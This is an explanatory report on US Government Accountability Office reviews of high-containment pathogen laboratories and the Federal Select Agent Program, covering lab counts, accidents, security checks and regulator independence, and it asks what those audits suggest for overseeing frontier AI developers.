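# Government Accountability Office audits of high-containment laboratories as a model for AI oversight

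## What GAO does, what a high-containment laboratory is, and which AI companies are meant

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency of the US Congress. It evaluates federal programs, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. Since the 2000s, GAO has repeatedly examined how the federal government oversees laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Inspectors general, the audit offices inside federal departments, have examined some of the same issues. Their work is relevant to how a public auditor without regulatory powers could find out whether anyone is controlling the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which a few private companies develop.

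### How GAO works

GAO is part of the legislative branch, outside the departments it audits. The law gives its powers to its head, the Comptroller General, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for a single 15-year term. Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows removal only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress on a listed ground such as neglect of duty, so the president cannot dismiss a Comptroller General acting alone.

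The post of Comptroller General, the head of GAO, has had no confirmed holder since December 30, 2025, when Gene Dodaro's term ended and Orice Williams Brown became acting head, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General* page. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. GAO, which has a staff of about 3,000, has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had appropriated, and the administration answers that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but the full Senate had not yet voted (Heckman 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). The outcome matters to anyone who wants an audit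 of a contested subject, because the Comptroller General decides what GAO examines on its own initiative and whether it sues an agency that withholds records.

Two sections of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Money and Finance*, set the terms of most GAO reviews. Section 716, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, gives GAO the right to see agency records. Section 717 allows the Comptroller General, either House of Congress by order, or a committee with jurisdiction over the matter to start an evaluation. The evaluation must be of "a program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". An older power, in section 712, covers the receipt, disbursement and use of public money. None of these sections makes a private company a subject of review in its own right.

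Most GAO work begins with a mandate from Congress or a letter from its members. GAO's 2017 *Congressional Protocols* gives first priority to mandates, then to requests from the leaders of Congress and its committees, then to requests from individual members. Committee leaders include the ranking member, who heads the minority party on a committee, so GAO's policy allows the minority party to request a review without the chair's consent. GAO reserves only a limited share of its resources for work it starts itself.

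GAO usually accepts or declines a request within ten business days. It considers its workload, any overlapping investigation, its own competence, and whether the entity or program "receives federal funds or is carried out under existing federal law". A request about an AI company could easily fail on that last point.

Once GAO has staff free for an accepted request, a team spends about three months designing the method, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) set out its dealings with the agency under review:

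- GAO sends a letter that gives the subject, the source of the work and the main questions.
- The agency arranges an entrance conference within 14 days of GAO's request. There the auditors explain what records, officials and sites they need.
- After collecting and analyzing the evidence, GAO holds an exit conference to confirm that the facts are current, correct and complete.
- The agency receives a draft, generally with 7 to 30 days to comment.

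Section 718, *Availability of draft reports*, in the U.S. Code prevents an agency from delaying a report by not commenting on the draft. It also requires GAO to state in the final report which findings changed significantly because of the agency's comments, and why. Other directly affected parties may also comment, presumably including a company whose conduct a draft described. GAO typically issues the report about two weeks after it receives the comments. The member of Congress who requested the report may then delay its public release for up to 30 days, but a report that Congress mandated becomes public immediately.

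GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review of how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) weighs the risks of pathogen research, shows how long a GAO review can take. GAO worked on it from January 2024 to January 2026, published it on January 20 and released it to the public 30 days later, on February 19. AI companies would release several generations of models during a review of that length.

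After GAO makes a recommendation, follow-up consists mostly of reporting requirements and pressure. Section 720 of the U.S. Code's title on *Money and Finance* requires the head of an agency to tell GAO and several congressional committees in writing, within 180 days, what the agency has done or plans to do, but it does not require the agency to carry out the recommendation. GAO lists open recommendations in a public database, and the *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) required agencies to report outstanding ones alongside their annual budget requests, where the committees that control their funding will see them. These duties apply only to federal agencies, so section 720 would not require a private company to respond to a GAO recommendation.

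### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates from inside a federal department and reports to both the department's head and Congress, while GAO is outside the department and answers to Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of large departments and the Senate confirms them. In many smaller agencies, the agency head appoints the inspector general.

GAO has its own inspector general, who reports to both the Comptroller General and Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General appoints and supervises the inspector general and can remove them, but must send Congress detailed reasons 30 days before a removal. The inspector general must keep both the Comptroller General and Congress informed of fraud and other serious problems.

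GAO can compare several departments, whereas an inspector general examines one closely. This is important in fields like pathogen research, where different departments run, fund and regulate laboratories. Inspectors general and GAO follow the same auditing standards, which GAO issues. GAO also meets periodically with inspectors general at the agencies it audits most, to coordinate work and avoid duplication.

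### High-containment laboratories and select agents

American laboratories take their safety terms from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that describes four biosafety levels. Each level is a minimum set of practices, safety equipment and building controls that adds to the one below, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). A high-containment laboratory is one built to level 3 or 4.

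| Level | Typical agents | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Ordinary good practice, such as hand washing and no food at the bench |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that may splash or create aerosols |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when a person inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inward |
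| 4 | Agents that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | A separate building or isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

The institution that does the work decides which level a project needs. The manual is advice, although some federal agencies make following it a condition of certain grants.

Binding federal regulation applies to particular pathogens and toxins, which the government lists as "select agents" because they could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The coronavirus that causes SARS is one. A laboratory may hold a select agent only if it registers with the Federal Select Agent Program and accepts inspection. CDC, which is part of HHS, runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture. The requirements are the same whether a company or a university owns the laboratory.

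The select agent list only partly overlaps with the biosafety levels. For example, tuberculosis research can require level 3, but the tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent.

CDC, NIH and the Army run high-containment laboratories, as do universities (often on federal grants), state health departments, pharmaceutical companies and commercial testing firms. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The estimate covers all kinds of pathogen research, so it is at best a rough guide to who owns the level 3 and level 4 laboratories.

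Apart from the select agent rules, the government influences laboratories mainly through funding. Several federal policies on risky experiments apply only to federally funded research. In June 2025, for example, NIH suspended funding for projects involving dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger traits such as easier transmission. Such a suspension does not restrict experiments that a company funds itself.

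Some laboratories therefore fall outside both systems. A company that studies tuberculosis at level 3 with its own money holds no select agent and has signed no grant conditions. General workplace-safety law still applies, but no federal program routinely registers such a laboratory or inspects its containment. A state laboratory that funds itself and holds no select agents is in much the same position.

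### Four meanings of "audit"

People who call for an audit of AI companies can mean quite different things by it.

A financial audit tests whether an organization's accounts are accurate and follow accounting rules. GAO audits the federal government's consolidated accounts every year. An AI company's outside accountants do the same for its revenue and debts, and their opinion does not cover whether its models are safe.

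A compliance audit tests whether an organization has met specific requirements in a law, license or contract. For example, an auditor might check a registered laboratory's inventory against the select agent rules. A laboratory can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if the rules don't address the main hazard.

A performance audit examines whether a program works by comparing evidence with stated criteria. The criteria can come from guidance and good practice as well as from law, so an auditor can criticize an agency that has broken no rule. In its 2026 review of HHS, for example, GAO compared the department's procedures for reviewing risky research with the biosafety manual and with federal standards for internal control. It then compared what HHS tells the public with a transparency standard from GAO's own list of the elements of effective oversight. It drew on policies, forms,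 project data, and interviews with officials and eight outside experts. GAO found that the procedures generally covered the risks of a pathogen and an experiment and the steps to reduce them, but that HHS did not always share key information about these reviews with the public. GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

The fourth meaning, used in AI, is a technical evaluation. Testers run a model on set tasks and score the results, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it refuses to help someone grow a pathogen. The evaluation covers only the model, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the company would notice if its next model did badly, or would delay the release. A performance audit can establish that a company or an agency runs its tests on schedule and acts on the results, but it can leave open whether the tests are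 the right ones.

Most of GAO's laboratory reviews were performance audits. GAO also has an investigative team that follows separate standards and does not notify the agency under investigation in advance, because doing so might jeopardize the investigation.

### The AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are also frontier developers. The term excludes companies that only build products on another company's model. Chinese companies also train strong models, but an American auditor's legal powers matter mainly for American companies.

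In its laboratory reviews, GAO mostly audited federal agencies that ran, funded or regulated laboratories. Even when a laboratory belonged to a university or a company, a federal program often had files on it, and GAO could audit that program. AI developers are private companies, and as of early December 2026 no federal body registers and inspects them as the Federal Select Agent Program does holders of select agents. Since section 717 calls for a government program as the subject, a request to audit OpenAI would have to become a request to audit something the government does with or about OpenAI, such as buying its software or agreeing to test its models. The closest counterparts among laboratories are those that are privately funded and hold no select agents, and federal oversight barely reached them.

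## How GAO found that no agency knew how many laboratories there were

In three reviews published between 2007 and 2013, GAO examined how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. It never got a total, because no federal agency had one. GAO could count only the laboratories registered to hold select agents, so it missed those with no duty to register, including privately funded ones. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) gave preliminary findings to a House subcommittee. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) was the full review, and *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) followed up on what the government had done since.

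### How GAO counted

GAO first surveyed 12 federal departments and agencies that owned, used, funded or regulated high-containment laboratories. GAO asked whether each had a mission to track the number of laboratories, whether it needed to know the number, and whether it knew. All 12 answered that they had no such mission and did not know the number.

Several agencies said they needed to know how many high-containment laboratories there were. If there were another anthrax attack, investigators would want a list of every place that could have prepared the material. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily carry a small amount of a select agent to an unregistered laboratory and grow more there.

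GAO then looked for laboratories itself. It used public sources to list 724 people likely to know about one, such as biosafety officers, and put a questionnaire online in April and May 2007. Of these, 295 (41 percent) replied. The survey could not yield a total because GAO had no complete list of laboratories to sample from and two people could reply for the same institution. However, a number of respondents said their institutions had high-containment laboratories that held no select agents, which showed that unregistered laboratories existed.

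GAO relied on select agent registrations for its numbers, which were incomplete but required by law. It also visited federal, military, university and commercial laboratories, mainly to learn about accidents.

Counting was a problem throughout because "laboratory" might mean a single room at one registered organization and a whole suite at another. CDC had two buildings with level 4 capacity, one containing two separate laboratories and the other four. Floor area would have been a more meaningful measure, but the figures were often unavailable. Anyone counting AI models or training runs would similarly have to decide what counts as one.

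### The numbers and what they omit

For most of the 50 years before these reviews, only two American sites had level 4 laboratories: the Army's at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and CDC's in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000. In 2007 GAO reported that the total had risen from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15. Two years later it reported seven in operation and expected 13. The earlier figure was higher because it included laboratories that were still under construction or only planned. The two reviews also listed different laboratories among the original five. The 2007 list included a small NIH laboratory that was actually operating at an enhanced level 3, and the 2009 list had one in Galveston, Texas, instead.

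CDC officials believed they knew of every working level 4 laboratory, reasoning that nobody would pay for one without planning to work on select agents. But GAO pointed out that a state laboratory then under construction in Richmond, Virginia, could test its systems with simulated agents and do its diagnostic work without live ones, in which case it would have no legal duty to register.

Level 3 laboratories were far more numerous and much harder to count. The table shows those registered with CDC.

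| Owner | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 130 | 395 |
| State and local government | 118 | 295 |
| Universities | 120 | 474 |
| Private nonprofit organizations | 28 | 125 |
| Commercial companies | 19 | 73 |
| Total | 415 | 1,362 |

The Department of Agriculture had another 281 laboratories on its own register in 2008. The total of 1,356 in GAO's 2007 testimony combined both registers, so comparing it with CDC's 1,362 for 2008 would wrongly suggest that growth had stopped. For 2010, GAO took its figure of 1,495 from a news article in *Science*.

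None of these figures gives a baseline from before the anthrax attacks. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so the series starts in 2004. Some of the first-year increase from 415 to 782 may reflect late registration rather than new construction. The only real before-and-after comparison at level 3 covers state public health laboratories, of which their trade association counted 69 in 2001 and 139 in 2003.

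The registers also omitted any laboratory without select agents, such as a company's self-funded tuberculosis laboratory. Some owners built laboratories to level 3 standards for future work but ran them at level 2 until then. Commercial companies accounted for only about 5 percent of CDC's 2008 total, and nobody in government could say whether this was because companies had few level 3 laboratories or because few of theirs held select agents.

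### Why the growth had no owner

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Congress then raised NIH's budget for biodefense research from $53 million in fiscal year 2001 to $1.5 billion in 2003. NIH's infectious disease institute paid for 13 regional level 3 laboratories and two level 4 laboratories at universities. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security planned their own laboratories, and states spent public health preparedness money on theirs. By March 2009, all 50 states had at least one public health laboratory at level 3.

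Each agency judged which laboratories its mission required and built them with its own appropriation and on its own budget cycle. GAO thought this was understandable in an emergency. But more than seven years later, GAO could find no government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed, and in 2014 it testified that it still could not find one.

When HHS commented on the draft of the 2009 review, it asked GAO to say prominently that no law or presidential order required any agency to know the total number of laboratories. GAO agreed and made the missing mandate its main finding. Even the select agent rules required each registered organization to assess only the risks of its own laboratories, so no one assessed the combined risk.

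Inspection did not keep pace either. CDC's select agent office had 25 inspectors in 2004, or about one for every 17 registered level 3 laboratories, and 28 in 2008, or about one for every 49. Its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million over the same period. GAO found no evaluation of how these changes had affected the quality of oversight.

### Do more laboratories mean more risk?

GAO wanted a count partly because it believed that more laboratories meant more risk. Its fullest explanation, in 2013, was that every laboratory has some chance of an accident and laboratories operate independently, so each additional one makes an accident somewhere in the country more likely.

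This can be put as a formula. If laboratory *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident nationwide is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

and the expected number of accidents is the sum of all the *p<sub>i</sub>*. Adding a laboratory with any risk at all raises both.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy denied that there had been an expansion or that it had increased overall risk. GAO answered that its conclusion holds even where newer safety controls make an individual laboratory safer.

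That is correct as long as the older laboratories stay as they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 33 percent. Adding 1,000 new laboratories that are ten times safer raises it to about 39 percent, so the risk grows by much less than the number of laboratories.

The conclusion can be wrong if the expansion also makes existing work safer. A new building may replace an old one, as the Army planned at Fort Detrick. New laboratories may also take over dangerous work from places that contain it badly. HHS told GAO that many people thought hospital laboratories often had inadequate containment for certain high-risk work. If the 400 old laboratories in the example became as safe as the new ones, the chance of an accident would fall to about 13 percent, even with many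 more laboratories in total.

The number of registered laboratories rose from 415 to 1,362 in four years. For the expected number of accidents to stay level, the average risk per laboratory would have had to fall by about 70 percent, and nobody measured whether it did. GAO testified in 2007 that new laboratories would be riskier because they had less experience, but by 2009 it said only that the relative risk of new and established laboratories was unknown.

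The assumption of independence is also doubtful, though dropping it would probably strengthen GAO's case. New laboratories draw on the same inspectors and experienced staff as old ones, so adding more could make every laboratory somewhat less safe.

Still, the argument shows only the direction of the change, and GAO said it made no assumption about the size of the increase. A count alone can't show whether 1,362 laboratories are too many, because that depends on how harmful an accident would be and how much disease the research prevents.

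### What the accidents showed

GAO examined three incidents in 2007 and added a fourth in 2009. It chose them because they were well documented and illustrated different risks, and it did not claim they were typical.

The Texas A&M University case is the most instructive for an auditor. On February 9, 2006, a laboratory worker there became infected with *Brucella*, a select agent that causes fever and fatigue and can damage the nervous system. She had been cleaning a chamber used to turn the bacteria into an aerosol. She had experience with tuberculosis but was not authorized to work with *Brucella* and had no specific training in it. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but did not discover the infection, which neither she nor anyone else yet knew about. Her doctor first diagnosed flu, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis only in April.

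Federal rules required the university to report the infection immediately, but it did not. When GAO's team visited in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, officials who knew about the case did not mention it. The case became public about a year after the diagnosis, when a watchdog group found it in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law.

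CDC then found records showing that several other workers had raised antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported these cases either. University officials argued that an exposure counted only once symptoms appeared, and CDC disagreed. CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work in June 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. A routine inspection, a legal duty to report and a direct question from GAO had all failed to reveal the infection. Experts told GAO that no one knew whether many more cases like it had gone unreported.

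In June 2007 lightning cut the power to CDC's new level 4 building in Atlanta for about an hour. The backup generators could not supply it, because construction workers next door had cut a grounding cable and nobody at CDC had noticed. The fans that keep air flowing inward stopped. CDC objected that the laboratory had not yet opened, held no pathogens and would have stayed airtight anyway. GAO softened its wording about the possible consequences of a power loss but kept its finding that ordinary building codes did not require anyone to check the cable and that no code existed specifically for high-containment laboratories. CDC's select agent office took no action, because the building was not yet registered.

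In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in England, probably because live virus had leaked from cracked drains at a laboratory site. Investigators found that a disagreement over who should maintain a key pipe may have contributed.

The fourth case was the anthrax attacks. In 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had died the week before, was solely responsible. Experts told GAO that normal counting error could have hidden the loss of up to 5 percent of the spores in Ivins's flask, and a thief could grow more from a tiny sample. If inventories cannot reliably show that a pathogen is missing, it becomes more important to know which laboratories could grow it.

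### A single entity to keep count

In 2009 GAO recommended that the president's National Security Advisor name a single entity to regularly evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. The entity would determine how many laboratories the country needed, where and for what purpose, how much capacity already existed, what total risk the expansion had created, and what kind of oversight was needed. It would also develop national standards for building and running laboratories. GAO repeated the recommendation in testimony the day after the review came out. The White House later declined to adopt it.

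GAO contrasted the American system with Britain's, where a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the national safety regulator before starting work. The laboratory also needed the regulator's consent to work with genetically modified human pathogens, or a license to work with animal pathogens. Such rules produce a list of laboratories as a by-product, but they do not guarantee safety, since both organizations at Pirbright held licenses when the virus escaped.

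HHS agreed with the recommendations addressed to it but had doubts about central planning. It warned that needs would change every year and that agencies had different agendas and budgets. It also warned that a requirement to report every level 3 laboratory could burden private owners and would cost the government money. GAO accepted this last point.

Some scientists objected more strongly. The virologist Peter Palese told Katsnelson, in *Centralize biolab oversight* (2009), that existing restrictions were already driving good scientists away, and that stricter rules would stop neither accidents nor a malicious researcher. "We are oversighted enough," he said. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) gives some evidence of the burden, reporting that about 200 organizations gave away or destroyed their select agents rather than register.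 That figure does not show how much useful research was lost, and some of those organizations may have had little need for the agents.

Palese's objection applies better to licensing than to a register. GAO had asked for an entity to count and evaluate laboratories, and such an entity would not need the power to approve experiments. The Congressional Research Service thought that a register could improve planning but would do relatively little for security. It thought that licensing laboratories and staff might do more for security but would hinder research more.

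## How GAO tested laboratory safety and the regulators' own work

In a series of reviews between 2008 and 2026, GAO examined whether high-containment laboratories were safe. It checked fences and guards, compared written policies with a list of essentials, searched accident reports, audited the Federal Select Agent Program itself and looked at how HHS decides which risky research to fund.

### Fences, guards and windows

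For *Biosafety Laboratories* (2008), GAO's investigative team visited the five level 4 laboratories then registered and operating and assessed how well each could keep intruders out. GAO told CDC about the work by letter in January 2008 and discussed security with each laboratory's staff at the end of the visit, so this was not a covert test.

The investigators drew up a list of 15 controls from their own experience and commonly accepted principles of physical security. Each control was meant to deter, detect or delay intruders, or deny them entry. Examples include armed guards at public entrances, cameras on every outside door, vehicle barriers and no exterior windows leading directly into the laboratory. After reading each site's risk assessment and security plan, the investigators marked each control as present or absent.

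One laboratory had all 15 controls, and the others had 14, 13, 4 and 3. At HHS's request, GAO did not name the laboratories. At the laboratory with three controls, investigators saw a pedestrian walk into the building through an unguarded loading dock. The laboratory with four controls had a window that looked straight into the room where staff handled level 4 agents. Its guards were unarmed except for one supervisor, and an outside company monitored its alarms from another site.

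CDC had approved the security plans of both laboratories with weak security. Its regulations required a plan sufficient to prevent theft, loss or release, but did not require specific measures such as fences, cameras or guards. The three strong laboratories had more protection because they also had to meet stricter requirements from the federal agencies that owned or controlled them. Security officials at the two weak laboratories told GAO that their managers had little incentive to improve because the laboratories already met CDC's requirements. The comparison therefore tested the regulator as well as the laboratories.

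GAO recommended that CDC require specific perimeter controls at every level 4 laboratory. HHS answered that the sites differed because their risks differed, and that the regulations deliberately set objectives and let each laboratory decide how to meet them. HHS also asked what research supported the 15 controls, which experts GAO had consulted and whether anyone had peer-reviewed the list. GAO replied that it had used the same survey in earlier security assessments and that many of the controls were common sense. HHS agreed only to seek advice on whether such a rule was needed.

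HHS had a point about the list of 15 controls, because GAO gave them all the same weight, cited no study linking them to fewer break-ins and did not test whether any of them worked. The only control that all five laboratories had was perimeter lighting, and GAO relied on security officials' statements for that because its investigators visited during the day. But HHS did not address the loading dock or the window, which are hard to justify however the risk is assessed.

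GAO also left out the threat from insiders, such as the Army microbiologist whom the FBI had just blamed for the anthrax attacks.

In 2009 GAO reassessed the two weak laboratories for a follow-up report, also titled *Biosafety Laboratories*. Both had improved their perimeter security, although CDC had taken only limited action. Significant differences remained among the five laboratories.

### Written policies

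Federal laboratories had several serious lapses in 2014 and 2015. CDC may have exposed its own staff to live anthrax bacteria. Decades-old vials of smallpox turned up in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) storage room on the NIH campus. The Department of Defense found that one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax.

In a review published in March 2016, GAO asked whether the government had adequate rules for its own high-containment laboratories. Eight departments and 15 of their component agencies owned all of them. GAO looked for six elements in their policies:

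- a duty to report incidents, saying which ones, to whom and when
- defined roles and responsibilities
- training for people who handle dangerous agents
- an inventory of those agents
- inspections
- a requirement to follow the federal biosafety manual, or at least a reference to it

GAO took the elements from federal standards for internal control, the biosafety manual and the weaknesses the recent lapses exposed. It collected policies between February and December 2015, interviewed officials from all 23 bodies and visited three sites.

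Only NIH's own policies contained all six elements. Five departments and nine agencies had incomplete policies, and the other three departments and five agencies had none of their own. Some of these were covered by a parent department's policies or relied on their agencies' policies, but the Department of the Interior had no policies at either level. CDC, which inspects other organizations' laboratories for the Federal Select Agent Program, had three of the six elements in its own policies. In July 2015 it had sent staff a memorandum on reporting incidents, but it had not made the memorandum part of agency policy.

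GAO also checked whether inspection results reached senior officials. Thirteen of the 14 agencies with working high-containment laboratories inspected them routinely. But senior officials at five departments and eight agencies did not routinely receive the results, and senior officials at four departments did not routinely receive incident reports. This was usually because no rule required anyone to send them. A department could therefore inspect its laboratories without its leaders learning that several laboratories were making the same mistake.

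The review produced 33 recommendations, mostly to complete or update policies and to report results to senior officials. Six departments generally agreed with all of theirs. Two said some of theirs needed no further action, but GAO disagreed.

The scores are a poor guide to which laboratories had accidents. The Army's policies included five of the six elements, and its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was the source of the live anthrax shipments. FDA, whose storage room held the smallpox, also had five. GAO scored the policies as they stood in December 2015, so some may have been weaker when the lapses happened. Even so, a good policy is not enough by itself to make laboratory work safe.

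### Pathogens that were not dead

In August 2016, GAO published a review of failures to inactivate pathogens. Inactivation makes a pathogen unable to cause disease but keeps the features that researchers need, for example to develop a vaccine. If it fails and nobody notices, live material leaves containment and reaches people who are not protected against it. Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway sent 575 shipments of incompletely inactivated anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world.

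GAO wanted to know how often inactivation had failed from 2003 through 2015. The Federal Select Agent Program gave it a list of 10 incidents. GAO then searched the program's database of reported thefts, losses and releases and found 11 more, which the program confirmed. NIH collects separate reports on pathogens that contain recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and its officials said at first that they knew of no such incidents. GAO found four in NIH's files. All four also involved select agents and were already among the 21.

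Even 21 was a minimum, for three main reasons. First, the reporting forms had no field for failed inactivation, so officials could not easily search for it. Second, laboratories generally had no federal duty to report an incident unless it involved a select agent or recombinant material. During its work, GAO learned of a failure with tuberculosis bacteria that only the laboratory itself had known about. Third, federal guidance did not clearly define inactivation, so researchers could disagree about whether an incident had occurred. HHS officials added that a failure may go unnoticed if nobody falls ill and nobody tests the material.

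Eleven of the 21 incidents happened at federal laboratories, five at universities and five at private laboratories. Eight involved anthrax, whose spores are especially hard to kill, and 15 involved chemical methods alone. Agency officials said none caused an infection, severe illness or death.

These figures can't show which laboratories or methods are most dangerous, because nobody knows how many times each laboratory inactivates a pathogen. Suppose, hypothetically, that chemical methods failed 15 times in 150,000 uses and irradiation failed once in 1,000. Chemical methods would account for most of the failures, even though irradiation failed ten times as often per use. As with the number of laboratories, the total also depends on the unit of counting, since all 575 shipments from Dugway count as one incident.

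The case histories give more detail about causes. In June 2014, CDC researchers believed that anthrax samples were dead and moved them to a laboratory with a lower safety level, potentially exposing up to 70 staff. CDC blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. In December 2014, CDC scientists mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live set out of a level 4 laboratory. In about a quarter of the 21 incidents, the procedure itself was at fault. For example, one private laboratory had copied another's chemical method for a brain-infecting virus without checking that the method worked under its own conditions.

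GAO's access to these histories depended partly on the laboratories' voluntary cooperation. It asked to interview officials at all 10 laboratories on the program's original list, but one university and one private laboratory declined. GAO still had the incident reports that those laboratories had to file with the government.

The review also found uneven enforcement. The Federal Select Agent Program had referred failed inactivations at various laboratories for investigation, but not two that happened in HHS's own laboratories in 2014. The program had no consistent written criteria for deciding which incidents to refer. GAO made six recommendations to HHS and the Department of Agriculture, including better forms, fuller guidance on testing inactivation methods and consistent criteria for enforcement. Both departments agreed.

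### Auditing the regulator

In October 2017, GAO published an audit of the Federal Select Agent Program, which then oversaw 276 registered organizations, each of which might have several laboratories. GAO judged the program against five elements of effective oversight that it had already used for nuclear safety and for oil and gas, where accidents are also rare but can do great harm. None of the elements is specific to biology, so an auditor could also apply them to AI.

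Before using the list, GAO asked program officials, two professional societies and a group of experts whether it suited select agents, and they generally agreed that it did. GAO drew its evidence from program documents and inspection data, interviews at 18 registered laboratories and a two-day meeting of 18 experts. It did not assign numerical scores.

| Element | What it requires of the overseer | How the program fared |
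|---|---|---|
| Independence | Structural separation from the organizations it oversees | CDC and the Department of Agriculture both owned laboratories that the program regulated |
| Ability to perform reviews | The access and working knowledge to check compliance | Inspectors could enter any registered laboratory without notice, but the program had not formally assessed which activities were riskiest |
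| Technical expertise | Enough staff with the expertise to assess safety and security | The vast majority of inspectors had advanced degrees, but there were gaps in staffing and training |
| Transparency | Access to key information for those most affected | The program published totals, but not where laboratories were, which agents they held or the details of violations |
| Enforcement authority | Clear and sufficient power to require compliance | The program had the power but had not used it consistently |

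The program had tried to separate its inspectors from its parent agencies' laboratories. In 2003, CDC moved its half of the program to an office that had no registered laboratories. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the Department of Agriculture agency responsible for the other half, changed its own reporting lines starting in 2013. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS leads inspections of CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment had CDC lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's laboratories.

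APHIS still led at least three inspections of Department of Agriculture laboratories after the amendment, including one of a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also continued to help inspect CDC laboratories, because APHIS had too little expertise in human pathogens. Two of the five elements, independence and technical expertise, conflict here because the people best able to inspect a CDC laboratory work for CDC.

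Program officials saw benefits in the arrangement because inspectors could ask their agencies' scientists about an unfamiliar technique and CDC's emergency office could respond quickly to an accident. But many of the experts said that a program made up of divisions of CDC and APHIS could not be entirely independent in overseeing those agencies' laboratories. Britain's regulator, by contrast, owns none of the laboratories it inspects. In 1974 Congress created the separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission after criticism that one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. GAO described these alternatives but did not recommend moving the program. It asked CDC and APHIS to follow their own agreement and to assess the risks of the present structure regularly, for example through outside reviews.

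Inspectors worked from checklists, and their visits lasted from a day to a couple of weeks. Many experts and laboratory representatives thought inspectors spent too much of that time counting vials and reading inventories. Some inspectors even checked that a "Rob" in a logbook matched a registered "Robert". Counting vials can easily miss the theft of a tiny sample. Laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003, and the serious recent incidents had all been safety failures.

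APHIS officials defended the emphasis on security by saying that Congress had created the program in response to terrorism. They added that checking whether a door has a lock is much easier than checking whether staff carry out procedures safely. British and Canadian regulators told GAO that strict inventory rules had done little to improve safety, and neither country counts vials at every inspection.

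CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. APHIS had given a security specialist the extra job of inspecting ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. About 27 percent of CDC's inspection reports in 2016 missed the 30-day target, and one took 224 business days. One laboratory lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

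**Transparency.** Secrecy had a purpose, since a public list of laboratories and their pathogens could help a thief. Many laboratory representatives thought the program already told the public enough, but they had more complaints about what it told laboratories. Some wanted to hear about accidents at other laboratories so they could avoid repeating them. GAO recommended that the program work out what more it could share with laboratories.

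From 2003 through 2016 the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. No federal laboratory had ever paid a civil fine under the program, although the law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation. HHS's inspector general, who can impose the fines, had decided not to fine federal laboratories, partly because the government would be paying itself. The 2016 review found better evidence of favoritism than these figures, because the program had not referred two HHS incidents but had referred the same kind of failure elsewhere. The figures alone don't prove favoritism, since GAO did not report how many serious violations federal laboratories had committed.

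HHS and the Department of Agriculture agreed with all 11 recommendations. The recommendations covered six separate actions, five of which GAO directed to both agencies. None concerned enforcement, where the program was already acting on the 2016 review and had just finished written guidance.

### Reviewing decisions to fund research

Inspection starts once a laboratory has a pathogen, but when researchers seek federal funding, the government can stop a dangerous experiment earlier by refusing to pay for it. Since 2017 HHS has had a department-level review for proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These pathogens could spread widely and kill many people even before researchers made them more transmissible or more harmful. The reviewers weigh the risks and benefits of a proposal and the researchers' capacity to do the work safely.

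In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms for identifying the proposals that need this review. Without them, officials could differ over which proposals to send, and some that need the review might not get it. GAO also recommended that HHS tell the public more about who the reviewers are, what expertise they have and how they apply the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

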